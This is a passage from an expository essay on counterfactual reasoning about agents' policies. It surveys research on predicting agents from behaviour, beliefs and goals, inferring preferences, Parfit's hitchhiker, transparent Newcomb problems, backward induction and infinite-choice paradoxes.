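Another of their experiments shows that a reset may have to restore more than the agent's internal state. Two agents saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn the correct way at the far end. One had an internal memory, while the other had none but did almost as well by walking along a different wall for each cue, so that its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed the agents across to the opposite wall, the agent with a memory still turned the correct way 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent without one did so in 10.7 per cent of runs after one cue and 0.4 per cent after the other. An analyst who restored this second agent's internal state but left it by the wrong wall would not have restored its record of the cue.

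### Learning from similar agents

Sometimes an analyst cannot rewind the agent, because it acted in the real world or its owner will not allow tests. Déletang and colleagues examined this case with an environment of two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. Each room has a closed gate, and one gate opens at random at the start. The analyst sees an unknown agent go through the open gate and take the red pill, and asks which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened.

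To answer this, they trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, then ran both many times to see how reliably each took its own colour. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Given that it took the red pill, the probability that it was a red-collecting agent was 0.996, and the probability that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room was 0.992. The second figure follows if a red-collecting agent takes the red pill with probability 0.996 in either room and a green-collecting agent does so with probability 0.004: 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992.

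Almost all of that confidence comes from the assumption that there are only two types. A deterministic agent could have any of four policies here, since it might take either colour in either room. Seeing it take red in one room eliminates two and leaves "always red" and "red here, green there". The analyst's single observation fits both equally well, and she prefers "always red" only because no agent in her population follows the other policy. The researchers accept this, and hold that an analyst can make meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent only if she has data or reasonable expectations about a population it belongs to. They also note that nobody can check such a claim when the agent can't be rerun.

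Their types describe what an agent wants, which is a first step towards inferring behaviour from beliefs and goals. But an observer needs a population even when she only experiments on copies. If she tests eight lamp machines from the same production line, she assumes they all compute the same policy, and the one she cares about may have a faulty part.

### Whether counterfactuals improve predictions

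Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) prove in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* that if an observer is logically omniscient, in a sense their model makes precise, adding the counterfactuals she has inferred to her records does not improve her predictions. For example, such an observer might infer from what she saw that the agent would have pressed at a red lamp on day two. Adding this to her records would not help her predict what it will do on day three.

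Each day in the model has a circumstance, such as the lamp's colour, and an outcome, such as a press. A complete record lists both for every day. A hypothesis is any set of complete records, so it can be a whole policy or a partial rule such as "it never presses on green days". The reasoner starts by giving each hypothesis a weight, then discards any that events refute. She considers an outcome more likely when the surviving hypotheses that imply it have more total weight. To answer a question about a history that did not happen, she uses only hypotheses compatible with both the actual history and the imagined one.

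Suppose that every hypothesis she gives any weight to and can use for the question about day two implies that the machine would have pressed. She is then certain that it would have, and she adds the press to her records as if she had seen it happen. The new entry lets her discard any hypothesis that conflicts with it, but those hypotheses already had zero weight, because otherwise she would not have been certain. The totals and her predictions therefore stay the same.

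The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. The reasoner must have thought of every hypothesis at the outset and put all her information into the weights, and she may revise the weights only by discarding hypotheses that events refute. Few people could meet that standard, even for the lamp machine. Di Tillio and colleagues expect a similar result for counterfactuals that are only probable, under reasonable assumptions.

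Actual events can still change counterfactual beliefs, so the result does not make those beliefs idle or arbitrary either. In one of their examples, John studies for an exam instead of going to a party. If he fails, it becomes more likely that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

They also find that a Bayesian who gives weight only to single complete records has no counterfactual beliefs. After three green days, every record with a red lamp on day two has been ruled out, and the remaining records contain nothing about a red lamp on that day. An observer with a prior over policies does not have this problem, because a three-day policy is a set of eight records, one for each sequence of colours.

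Her beliefs about policies therefore go beyond her predictions of what she will see. As with the randomised machine and its hidden bit, two observers can predict a day equally well and still disagree completely about what the agent would have done if the other colour had come up, because they have different beliefs about which response to red goes with which response to green.

Real observers are not logically omniscient, and Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may be vital to them for finding and testing hypotheses. An engineer who has given most of her weight to "never" might ask herself what the machine would do at a red lamp, and only then wonder why anyone would fit a colour sensor to a machine that ignores colour. She then gives more weight to "red today". Her prediction for the next red day changes because she has noticed something her earlier weights left out, even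 though she has made no new observations. But Di Tillio and colleagues also warn that people may choose counterfactuals that suit their existing political views and then cite them as support.

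## Predicting the agent from its beliefs and goals

Suppose an observer knows that the lamp machine's goal is to bring the caretaker whenever the lamp is red, and that its model of the world correctly includes the bell in his office. She has never seen the lamp red or opened the casing, but she can still predict that the machine would have pressed at GR, because pressing would have achieved its goal. One goal can fill in many unseen rows, so this method can go well beyond a preference for simple policies. It also assumes more, namely that the machine chooses what is best according to its own model, and that the observer knows enough about its goal and model to work out what that is.

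We can predict a machine from its beliefs and goals if its choices are the right ones given some model of the world and some goal. Describing it this way need not imply anything about how it works inside.

### Ruling out actions after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can conclude without knowing the agent's model. They represent that model as a structural causal model, the kind that Buesing and colleagues used for randomised agents. It includes the agent's decision, the information available to the agent, and a utility Y between 0 and 1. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected Y according to this model, which may differ from the real mechanisms. They link the model to reality by assuming grounding, which means that for every decision the agent could take in its original environment, the model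 gives the right probabilities for everything that might follow.

The observer knows those probabilities too. She has records of what followed each decision, including the utility, but she knows neither the real mechanisms nor the agent's model of them. Such records can come from the agent's own behaviour only if it sometimes tried each decision. As Bellot and colleagues note, this excludes data from a fully deterministic policy. Watching a lamp machine that never presses, for example, would not show her what pressing does. She would have to watch the agent while it was still exploring.

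When someone changes the environment and the agent knows about the change, its preference gap between two decisions is the difference between the expected utilities its model gives them after the change. The agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is provably suboptimal, meaning that no model that fits the data makes it the best. It is strongly predictable if only one decision could be the best.

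In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, a variable Z with values 0 and 1. Utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have Z = 1. Of these patients, all do well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0. Doctors want to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone.

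For patients whose Z would have been 1 anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the system's model must match the data about them. The other 60 per cent had Z = 0, and the data don't show how they would respond if Z were 1, so the model could predict that all of them would do well or that none would.

| Share of patients who do well when Z is 1 for everyone | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
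| Lowest possible | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest possible | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One model that fits the data | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Another model that fits the data | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8. The two models in the table both match everything she has seen, but the better treatment differs between them.

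She could have ruled out one treatment if Z = 1 had been more common. Suppose the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stay the same, and these patients make up a fraction p of all patients. After the change, treatment 1 succeeds in at least a fraction p of cases, and treatment 0 in at most p/2 + (1 − p). If p is above two-thirds, the first figure is larger, so treatment 0 is suboptimal under every model that fits. Because there are only two treatments, the system would then also be strongly predictable.

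The paper's first theorem gives the general condition. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no utility and no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* after someone sets Z to z if, for some other decision d,

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here P_d stands for the probabilities in the data when the agent takes decision d. The left side is the worst case for d and the right side is the best case for d*. The condition is exact, because whenever it fails there are two models that both fit the data but disagree about which decision is better. If z never occurred in the data, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the observer can rule out nothing. This happens if she has only seen the lamp machine on green days and someone then fixes the lamp at red.

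Data from several environments can tighten the bounds, especially if experimenters in some of them have already set some of the variables that are about to change. But if the agent learns only that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever data she has. Knowing how common each blood pressure is in the new population helps a little. In a version of the example with older patients, 90 per cent have Z = 1 instead of 40 per cent. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is then −0.55, but the lower bound on treatment 0's advantage is −1, which gives no information.

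### Imperfect agents

Few real agents have exactly correct beliefs or always choose the best option, and the observer may be unable to measure what they are really pursuing. Bellot and colleagues therefore relax these assumptions and recalculate the medical example for two of the relaxations. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure in the table were above zero.

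| Assumption about the system | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |

An agent may also fail to notice small differences between options. If it reliably prefers the better option only when the gap exceeds some amount λ, the observer needs a figure above λ rather than above zero. The third row depends on her knowing something about how the system's own measure relates to the outcome she records. If she knows nothing, both figures fall to −1 and prediction is impossible.

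Knowledge of causal structure, by contrast, tightens the bounds, because fewer models fit what she knows. For example, she may know that blood pressure and outcome have no hidden common cause once some third variable is taken into account.

Some of the agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from anything it does. By one standard, a decision is fair only if it would have been just as good for the person had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the data never rule out that the agent believes its decisions meet this standard, and never show that it comes close to believing so.

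### Recovering a world model from a policy

An observer who has the agent's policy, not just records of its behaviour, may be able to work out a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses an action based on a goal and a history. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences.

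The method uses either-or goals. Suppose pressing the button on a green day turns the lamp red the next morning with probability 0.7, and an operator can set the lamp machine's goal.

1. The operator offers two ways to succeed. The machine can press today, and then the lamp must turn red after more than r of the next ten presses on green days. Or it can leave the button alone today, and then the lamp must turn red after at most r of ten such presses.
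2. The observer reads the machine's first action from its policy. This action commits the machine to one of the alternatives, so it shows which one the policy treats as more likely to succeed.
3. She repeats this for every r from 0 to 10 and notes where the first action changes.

The chance of at most six reds is about 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so an optimal machine first stops pressing when r reaches 7. From that change in behaviour alone, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without ever watching the lamp respond to the button. More trials would narrow the range.

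A less than optimal agent switches less precisely. Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent achieves goals with 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent, its policy determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. For rare transitions, the error may be large compared with the probability, so an agent can be competent without having learned much about them.

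The length of the goals is essential. If every goal concerns only the next state, a single policy can be optimal whatever the transition probability is, so the probability can't be recovered from that policy. A deterministic policy is also not enough by itself. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often cited as proof that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that any deterministic policy counts as a model under the theorem, including one that always takes the same action. The policy "Never" would qualify, although its table contains no information about lamps or bells.

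They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this uneven competence by bounding the error for each transition separately, using the agent's performance on goals chosen to isolate that transition. Cifuentes extends the original result to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random.

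To predict what a mistaken agent would do, an observer needs the agent's own model of the world rather than an accurate one. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's model if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model, rather than in reality. The observer has to assume that the agent meets this condition. The original theorem proves only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An observer who has recovered the model can work out what would be best for a new goal, but to predict that the agent would do it, she must assume that its competence extends to that goal.

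The recovered model may also not be enough for her to predict the agent after a change like the one in the medical example. Suppose the lamp and a buzzer always come on together. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp, and an agent can pursue its goals without knowing which. If someone then fixes the lamp at red by hand, the agent's best action may depend on whether the buzzer will sound, and she can't infer from its earlier policy what it believes about the buzzer.

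### Keeping the old policy or choosing a new one

In the medical example, the system knows about the second drug and works out again what is best. In the earlier response counterfactuals, the lamp machine responded to the red lamp using the policy it already had. These two suppositions can give opposite predictions.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of query about the effects of a change. It uses structural causal games, which add decisions and utilities for several agents to a structural causal model. In a post-policy query, the change comes after the agents have chosen their policies, which they keep. In a pre-policy query, the agents know about the change when they choose their policies, so they may choose differently.

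The running example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system receives information about whether the worker has a degree, but not about whether they are hard-working. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if they are hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

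Suppose the system's policy is to hire workers without degrees and reject those with them, and that no worker goes to university. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own policy alone. The worker gets the job without paying for a degree, and the firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates because none apply. Now suppose that a law makes every worker go to university.

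| | System keeps its old policy | System chooses a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | rejected | hired |
| Worker's average payoff | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Firm's average payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the old policy, workers pay for university and are then turned away. If the system chooses again, it has to treat all applicants alike, because everyone now has a degree. Hiring them all gives the firm an average of 0.5, while rejecting them all gives −0.5, so the system hires them.

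In this case the new policy is easier to predict than the old one. An observer can tell from the payoffs alone that a system that chose again would hire graduates. But before the law, the system never used its entry for graduates, and a policy of hiring everyone would also have been an equilibrium and would have produced the same decisions. Even an observer who knew all the payoffs and had watched every hiring decision could not tell what the old policy would do with a graduate.

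Hammond and colleagues stress that the two queries differ in what the agents know when they choose, not in the order of events. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each agent knows about only some of the changes, such as when workers know about the law but the hiring system has no information about it.

A deterministic agent that revises its policy still has a policy in a wider sense. Suppose the firm also runs an updating program that reads the news and rewrites the hiring rule. If the hiring and updating programs are both deterministic, together they form a deterministic agent whose observations include the news. The "new policy" is the part of that agent's larger table covering histories in which the government announces the law. For the question to be clear, the observer must therefore say whether the agent includes the updating program and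 whether the imagined history includes the announcement.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and its goals, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a goal from a policy and a world model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the goal cannot be inferred without assumptions about how well the agent pursues it, even by an observer who knows the environment and the whole policy.

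They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. A perfectly rational planner would turn each reward function into the best policy for it, but people's planners have biases. For any policy and any reward function at all, there is a planner that turns the second into the first. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return that policy regardless. At least three pairs fit all fourteen rows of "red today":

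| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for pressing on red or not pressing on green, otherwise 0 | picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for pressing on red or not pressing on green, otherwise 0 | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | ignores the reward and follows "red today" |

A simplicity prior does not help. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table are close to that minimum, because each takes only a few more instructions than a program for the policy. A believable pair for a human would need far more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs over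 the believable one. They argue for this last step informally, without proving it, and the whole result depends on the choice of programming language, as does any result based on program length.

The first two pairs give the same predictions everywhere, because reversing both the reward and the planner always cancels out, so someone who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them. Someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants does need to choose, because success under one pair is failure under the other.

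The third pair, in which the machine ignores rewards, is more of a problem for prediction. Suppose an engineer rewires the button so that the bell rings only when nobody presses it. A machine that competently tries to bring the caretaker on red days will stop pressing on those days, provided its model includes the change. The machine that ignores rewards will carry on as before. So an observer who knows the old policy completely may still not know whether the agent would replace it. She could rewire the button and see, but the result would only add rows to the table, and a planner that ignores rewards could fit those as well.

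Bellot and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent at least approximately maximises expected utility, and that the data include the utility or something related to it. Everyday predictions of other people must rest on similar assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

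But the observer does not always need to identify the goal. Economists, including Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, have studied which counterfactual choices are identified even when preferences are not. Suppose a trader opens a stall whenever she expects to take more than £30 that day. An observer who assumes that she maximises profit can infer that a day's trading costs her £30 overall, but not what makes up that cost. She might spend £30 on food that she cannot resell, or buy £100 of equipment each morning and sell it for £70 each evening.

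If the council pays traders £10 for each day they open, she will open whenever she expects to take more than £20, whichever account of her costs is right. Suppose instead that thieves start to steal unsold goods and equipment on half of all evenings, before she can resell anything. If she buys food, her threshold stays at £30. If she buys equipment, she recovers only £35 on average, so her threshold rises to £65. The observer cannot say whether she would open on a day when she expects to take £50, because her past choices fit both accounts equally well.

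## Circumstances the agent could never be in

Thieves never robbed the trader, but they could have, and nothing in her policy prevented it. Other circumstances are impossible for an agent because of its policy. A machine whose policy is never to press cannot reach the day after its first press. If an engineer has read its program and turns a lamp red only for machines that would press in response to a red lamp, this machine will never be shown one. Its table can still have rows for these circumstances, but it is less clear what those rows mean.

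### A hitchhiker who would not pay

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to town only if he will pay her $100 when they arrive. Suppose she always predicts correctly whether someone will pay. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But if he would refuse to pay, she leaves him in the desert.

The driver seems to be asking what the hitchhiker would do in town. The wiki entry *Perfect Predictor* points out that if he always refuses, it is unclear what she is predicting. In the story, she never makes a mistake and brings only people who will pay, so supposing that he is in town contradicts the rest of the story. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that he would pay and that he would refuse.

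Chris Leong's forum post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* compares a driver who predicts perfectly with one who is very slightly unreliable. The unreliable driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If she draws 1, she takes the hitchhiker to town whether or not he would pay, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. Suppose she draws 120 and leaves behind a hitchhiker who would not pay. The question of what he would have done in town then has a clear answer, because if she had drawn 1, he would have arrived there and refused to pay.

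Leong objects to answering the original question in the same way, by pretending that the perfect driver has a tiny chance of error, because an agent may want to treat the two drivers differently. For example, a hitchhiker might have a policy of paying only perfect predictors. He would refuse to pay the driver who draws numbers, so a perfect driver who used this method would predict a refusal and leave behind someone who would have paid her.

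### Inputs that represent impossible situations

Leong proposes that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an input, a sequence of observations that represents being in town. The driver can do this in three steps.

1. She picks an agent who could be in town after meeting a perfect driver, such as one who always pays.
2. She lists what that agent would observe there. In Leong's formal version, the list includes the full statement of the problem, as if an oracle had told the agent that the driver never errs.
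3. She feeds the list to the actual hitchhiker's program and reads the output.

If the program always refuses, the output is a refusal and she drives on. She has looked up the program's output for a history that cannot occur, without having to suppose that a non-payer is in town. Leong later realised that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole map from inputs to actions in advance, already works this way. The follow-up post, *A Short Note on UDT*, adds that every agent must respond to an input somehow, even if only by doing nothing or crashing.

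The proposal is harder to interpret if the hitchhiker can work out that the input is impossible. If he knows his own program and can prove that he refuses on this input, he can infer that he is not really in town after meeting a perfect driver. Perhaps he is dreaming, or the driver is fallible. A driver who is right 99.99 per cent of the time has an even chance of making more than 6,900 correct predictions in a row, so no ordinary track record could show that she is perfect. Leong accepts in the first post that such an agent should allow for its model of the world being wrong.

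He might also suspect that he is a simulation the driver is running to make her prediction. That would give him a good reason to pay, because his answer would decide whether she rescues the real hitchhiker. But if his program makes him pay for this reason, the driver takes him to town, where he receives the same input and pays again. So the input was possible all along, and his proof that he would refuse must have contained a mistake, because a real non-payer refuses on this input whatever he concludes from it.

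The row therefore always has a definite entry, but the entry may be misleading. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay because he thinks he is dreaming shows only how he responds to evidence he does not believe. He might have paid if he had been sure he was in town.

A reader who commented on the follow-up had a related worry that treating observations only as an index for looking up actions discards what they help an agent understand about the world. Leong replied that the index is not arbitrary, because any agent who could be in town would take these observations to mean that it was. This reply assumes that payers and non-payers interpret observations alike, and the formal version ensures this by giving every agent the same procedure for turning observations into a description of the world. Two real programs might not share such a procedure. If one recognises the town from street signs and the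 other from satellite coordinates, the second program could get no information from a list of street signs.

The same reader preferred to imagine the desert and the town as separate scenes. We can picture the hitchhiker in town, remembering a driver who expected him not to pay and so would not have brought him there, and ask what he decides. The whole story is impossible, but the reader thought it real enough for us to find the agent in it and consider his choice. Leong answered that such an agent would have to reason from contradictory information. Some logics allow this without making every statement provable, but we would need a reason to choose one of them. The reader conceded that inputs are easier to describe, but thought them harder to reason about in unexpected examples.

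Leong's proposal accounts well for what the driver calculates, since she needs only the hitchhiker's output. It does not establish what a non-payer would do in town if the driver predicts perfectly, and Leong accepts that it replaces this question with a slightly different one. It also applies only if the hitchhiker's responses determine whether he gets to town. If a driver rescues only people who run a particular program, regardless of how they would respond, his predicted response does not explain why she leaves him behind.

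### The transparent Newcomb problem

The reader also compared the hitchhiker's situation to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent sees a small box containing $1,000 and a large box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the large one. A perfect predictor, who wants to reward agents who leave the small box, has already decided whether to fill the large one.

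That description fits two rules. Under the first, the predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. Under the second, the predictor fills it if the agent will in fact take only that box. The table lists the possible states of the large box for each deterministic policy.

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
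| takes large box only | takes large box only | full | full |
| takes large box only | takes both | full | full or empty |
| takes both | takes large box only | empty | neither |
| takes both | takes both | empty | empty |

Under the first rule, the predictor reads a single row of the agent's policy, as Leong's driver does, and every policy leads to one result. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full, because the predictor has read that action in the row. Under the second rule, the large box works like a screen that displays a correct prediction, and some policies have two fixed points or none. The agent in the third line cannot face this problem, although its policy specifies an action for both a full large box and an empty one.

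An agent's policy does not always rule out the circumstance that a predictor considers. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor bases a payment on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way, which could have happened whatever the agent's policy.

### Moves that a player never reaches

An agent can also rule out a circumstance by its own earlier action. Suppose players A and B take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

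| Point in the game | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| B stops at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| A stops at the third move | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, which starts from the last move.

1. At the third move, A gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so A stops.
2. At the second move, B expects this. B gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so B stops.
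3. At the first move, A expects B to stop. A gets 1 by stopping and 0 by continuing, so A stops at once.

Both players would have done better if nobody had stopped. The argument also relies on what A would do at the third move, which A's policy prevents the game from reaching. B has to consider that move only if A has already done something that, according to the argument, A would not do.

In game theory, a strategy gives a player an action at every point where she might have to move, including points that the strategy itself rules out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains. A therefore has four strategies. Two of them begin by stopping and differ only at the third move, so no record of play could distinguish them.

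A player who plans to stop at once does not need to plan for a later move, so the second instruction would be useless to A if a strategy were just a plan. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of "strategy" is inconsistent with how game theorists apply the term. He holds that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. In this game, one such consideration is what B expects A to do at the third move. If B expected A to continue there, B would also continue, and A would do better to continue at the start.

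A's unused entry may therefore describe B's expectations more than any intention of A's. This matters less if A is a deterministic program that an observer can inspect, because she can feed it a history in which both A and B continued and read its output. She still needs the whole program, because two programs that are equivalent under Wilson's definition can act differently after a move that neither makes.

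### What the other player should believe

B does not have A's program and has to predict the third move from A's goals. If B thinks A will continue there with probability q, continuing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to B, and stopping is worth 2, so B should continue if q is above one-third. If B still thinks A is rational, B will set q at zero, but A's first move was surprising. That move may have been a slip, in which case A will probably stop at the third move, or A may not be the kind of player B thought.

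A can anticipate this uncertainty. If A thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B would continue, continuing at the first move and stopping at the third is worth more than 1 on average, so A can rationally continue. B then has less reason to treat the first move as a mistake. B's conclusion from that move should depend partly on what A expected B to conclude.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Bicchieri and Reny's argument that B cannot consistently keep all the beliefs behind backward induction. The three steps of the induction require that both players are rational, that B knows A is rational, and that A knows both that B is rational and that B knows A is rational. If B also knows what A knows, B can repeat the whole induction and conclude that A will stop at once, so B's turn will never come. If it does come, B has to give up at least one of these beliefs. The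 non-payer who finds himself in town has the same problem.

Counterfactuals about circumstances an agent could never be in matter for the claim that rational players will follow backward induction. Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), they reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. Stalnaker proved that they need not, apparently using the same definitions. Halpern showed in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) that both theorems are correct. Both require that if a player were to reach any given point in the game, she would be rational there, but Aumann and Stalnaker interpret this counterfactual differently.

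Halpern illustrates the difference with another game, in which A, B and A again decide in turn whether to stop. Both players get 3 if nobody stops, 2 if A stops at once, 1 if B stops, and 0 if A stops at the third move. By backward induction, everyone should continue. But suppose A's strategy is to stop at once, and to continue at the third move if the game reaches it. B's strategy is to stop, and each player knows the other's strategy. Stopping is rational for A, who gets 2 by stopping and would get 1 by continuing. Whether B's strategy is rational depends on the interpretation.

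- For Aumann, we judge B's choice by what B actually knows. B knows that A would continue at the third move, so stopping gives B 1 when continuing would give 3. B's strategy is irrational.
- For Stalnaker, we judge it by what B would believe if A had continued at the first move. The surprise might leave B unsure whether A would continue again. It would then not be irrational for B to take a certain 1 and avoid the risk of 0.

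On Stalnaker's reading, both players are rational, their rationality is common knowledge, and A still stops at once. A would do the same thing at the third move on both readings. In the model, imagining that the game reaches an unexpected point doesn't change the players' strategies from that point on, but it can change what they believe about each other. As Stalnaker (1998) puts it in *Belief revision in games*, the rationality of a choice depends on the players' beliefs and on their policies for revising those beliefs after surprising information.

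Halpern recovers Aumann's theorem by requiring of these revisions that reaching an unexpected point never lead a player to consider possible a strategy for the rest of the game that she had previously ruled out. B violates this condition here by starting to wonder whether A would stop at the third move. Rich (2015), in *Rethinking common belief, revision, and backward induction*, also defends backward induction by restricting how players may revise their beliefs, and argues that the nature of common belief justifies the restriction.

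The disagreement doesn't affect the outcome of the first game. Suppose A continued at the first move while rationality was common knowledge. B would then actually get to move, so on either reading we would judge B by B's actual beliefs. B would expect A to stop at the third move, and so would stop at the second. A would have foreseen this and stopped at the first move. The two readings can still differ about what B would have done if A had unexpectedly continued.

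Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, find that players need to know only that everyone will be rational at later moves, not that everyone was rational at earlier ones. B can then treat the second move as the start of a new game. This is reasonable after one surprise, but if A had passed up ten good chances to stop in a longer game, B would need a strong reason to believe that A would take the next one. Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987 and later thought it was generally accepted that rational players would not necessarily follow it after someone had deviated.

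An observer who predicts an agent from its goals can be in B's position. Her prediction assumes that the agent is competent. If a competent agent would never have got into the circumstance she is asking about, supposing that this agent did gives her a reason to doubt that assumption. The agent's program would determine what it would do there, without any assumption about whether it is rational.

### Rules that nobody can always follow

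Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, describes a problem that comes from infinitely many circumstances, none of which seems problematic by itself. Imagine that time has no beginning. Every day a man decides whether to press a button, which gives him a chocolate the first time he presses it and a painful shock every time after that. A display tells him which he would get. It seems sensible for him to follow two rules:

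- If he has not pressed the button on any earlier day, he presses it.
- If he has pressed it on an earlier day, he leaves it alone.

He can follow these rules on any single day, but not on every day. If he never presses the button, he breaks the first rule daily. Suppose instead that he presses it on a Tuesday. By the second rule, he had not pressed it before then. So he had not pressed it before Monday either, and he did not press it that day, which breaks the first rule.

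If there had been a first day, he could have pressed the button then and never again. An agent that starts at a definite time can always follow its policy, because its first observation and its policy fix its first action, and it can work forwards from there. Without a first day, the man has no first action to work forwards from. His rules give exactly one action for every possible past, but no sequence of actions follows them on every day.

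Bacon argued in 2011 that someone who never faces the button could still be disposed to follow the rules on each day. For every day, it could be true that she would have pressed that day if she had been in the man's position and had never pressed before. Each of these counterfactuals is plausible, but an argument based on a 2012 result by the philosopher Kit Fine suggests that they cannot all be true. She counts as "idle through Monday" if she has not pressed on Monday or any earlier day.

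1. If she had been idle through Monday, she would have pressed on Tuesday, so she would not have been idle through Tuesday.
2. Now suppose only that she had been idle through some day or other. Either she was idle through Monday, and step 1 applies, or she had already pressed by Monday. In both cases, she would not have been idle through Tuesday.
3. The same reasoning works for every other day. So if she had been idle through some day or other, there would have been no day through which she was idle.

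The conclusion contradicts the supposition, yet it seems possible to be idle throughout some day. To keep all the counterfactuals, we have to reject a principle the argument uses. Step 2 assumes that we can replace a supposition with a logically equivalent one, and that whatever would be true under each of two suppositions would be true if at least one of them held. Step 3 assumes that if infinitely many things would each be true under a supposition, they would all be true together under it.

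The assumption in step 3 is false on David Lewis's theory, which evaluates counterfactuals by how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Bacon thinks this has strange results. Suppose a woman is under six feet tall, and worlds are more similar to ours the closer she is in them to her actual height. Then if she had been over six feet, she would have been less than half an inch over, less than a quarter of an inch over, and so on for every smaller amount, but no height over six feet fits all of these. Bacon also finds the claims in step 2 implausible even one at a time, since they imply that if the agent had been idle through some day or other, she would have pressed by any given date, however long ago. In his own theory, Fine rejects the replacement of equivalent suppositions, while Bacon prefers to reject the principle about combining two suppositions.

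The problem can also arise when the choices are divided among many agents. In a paradox that José Benardete published in 1964, a man sets out to walk a mile. One god will build a wall at the half-mile mark if the man gets that far, another will do so at the quarter-mile mark, another at the eighth-mile mark, and so on without end. The man cannot move any distance, because he would first have to pass marks where some god would have stopped him. But if he stays where he is, no god builds a wall, so none blocks his way.

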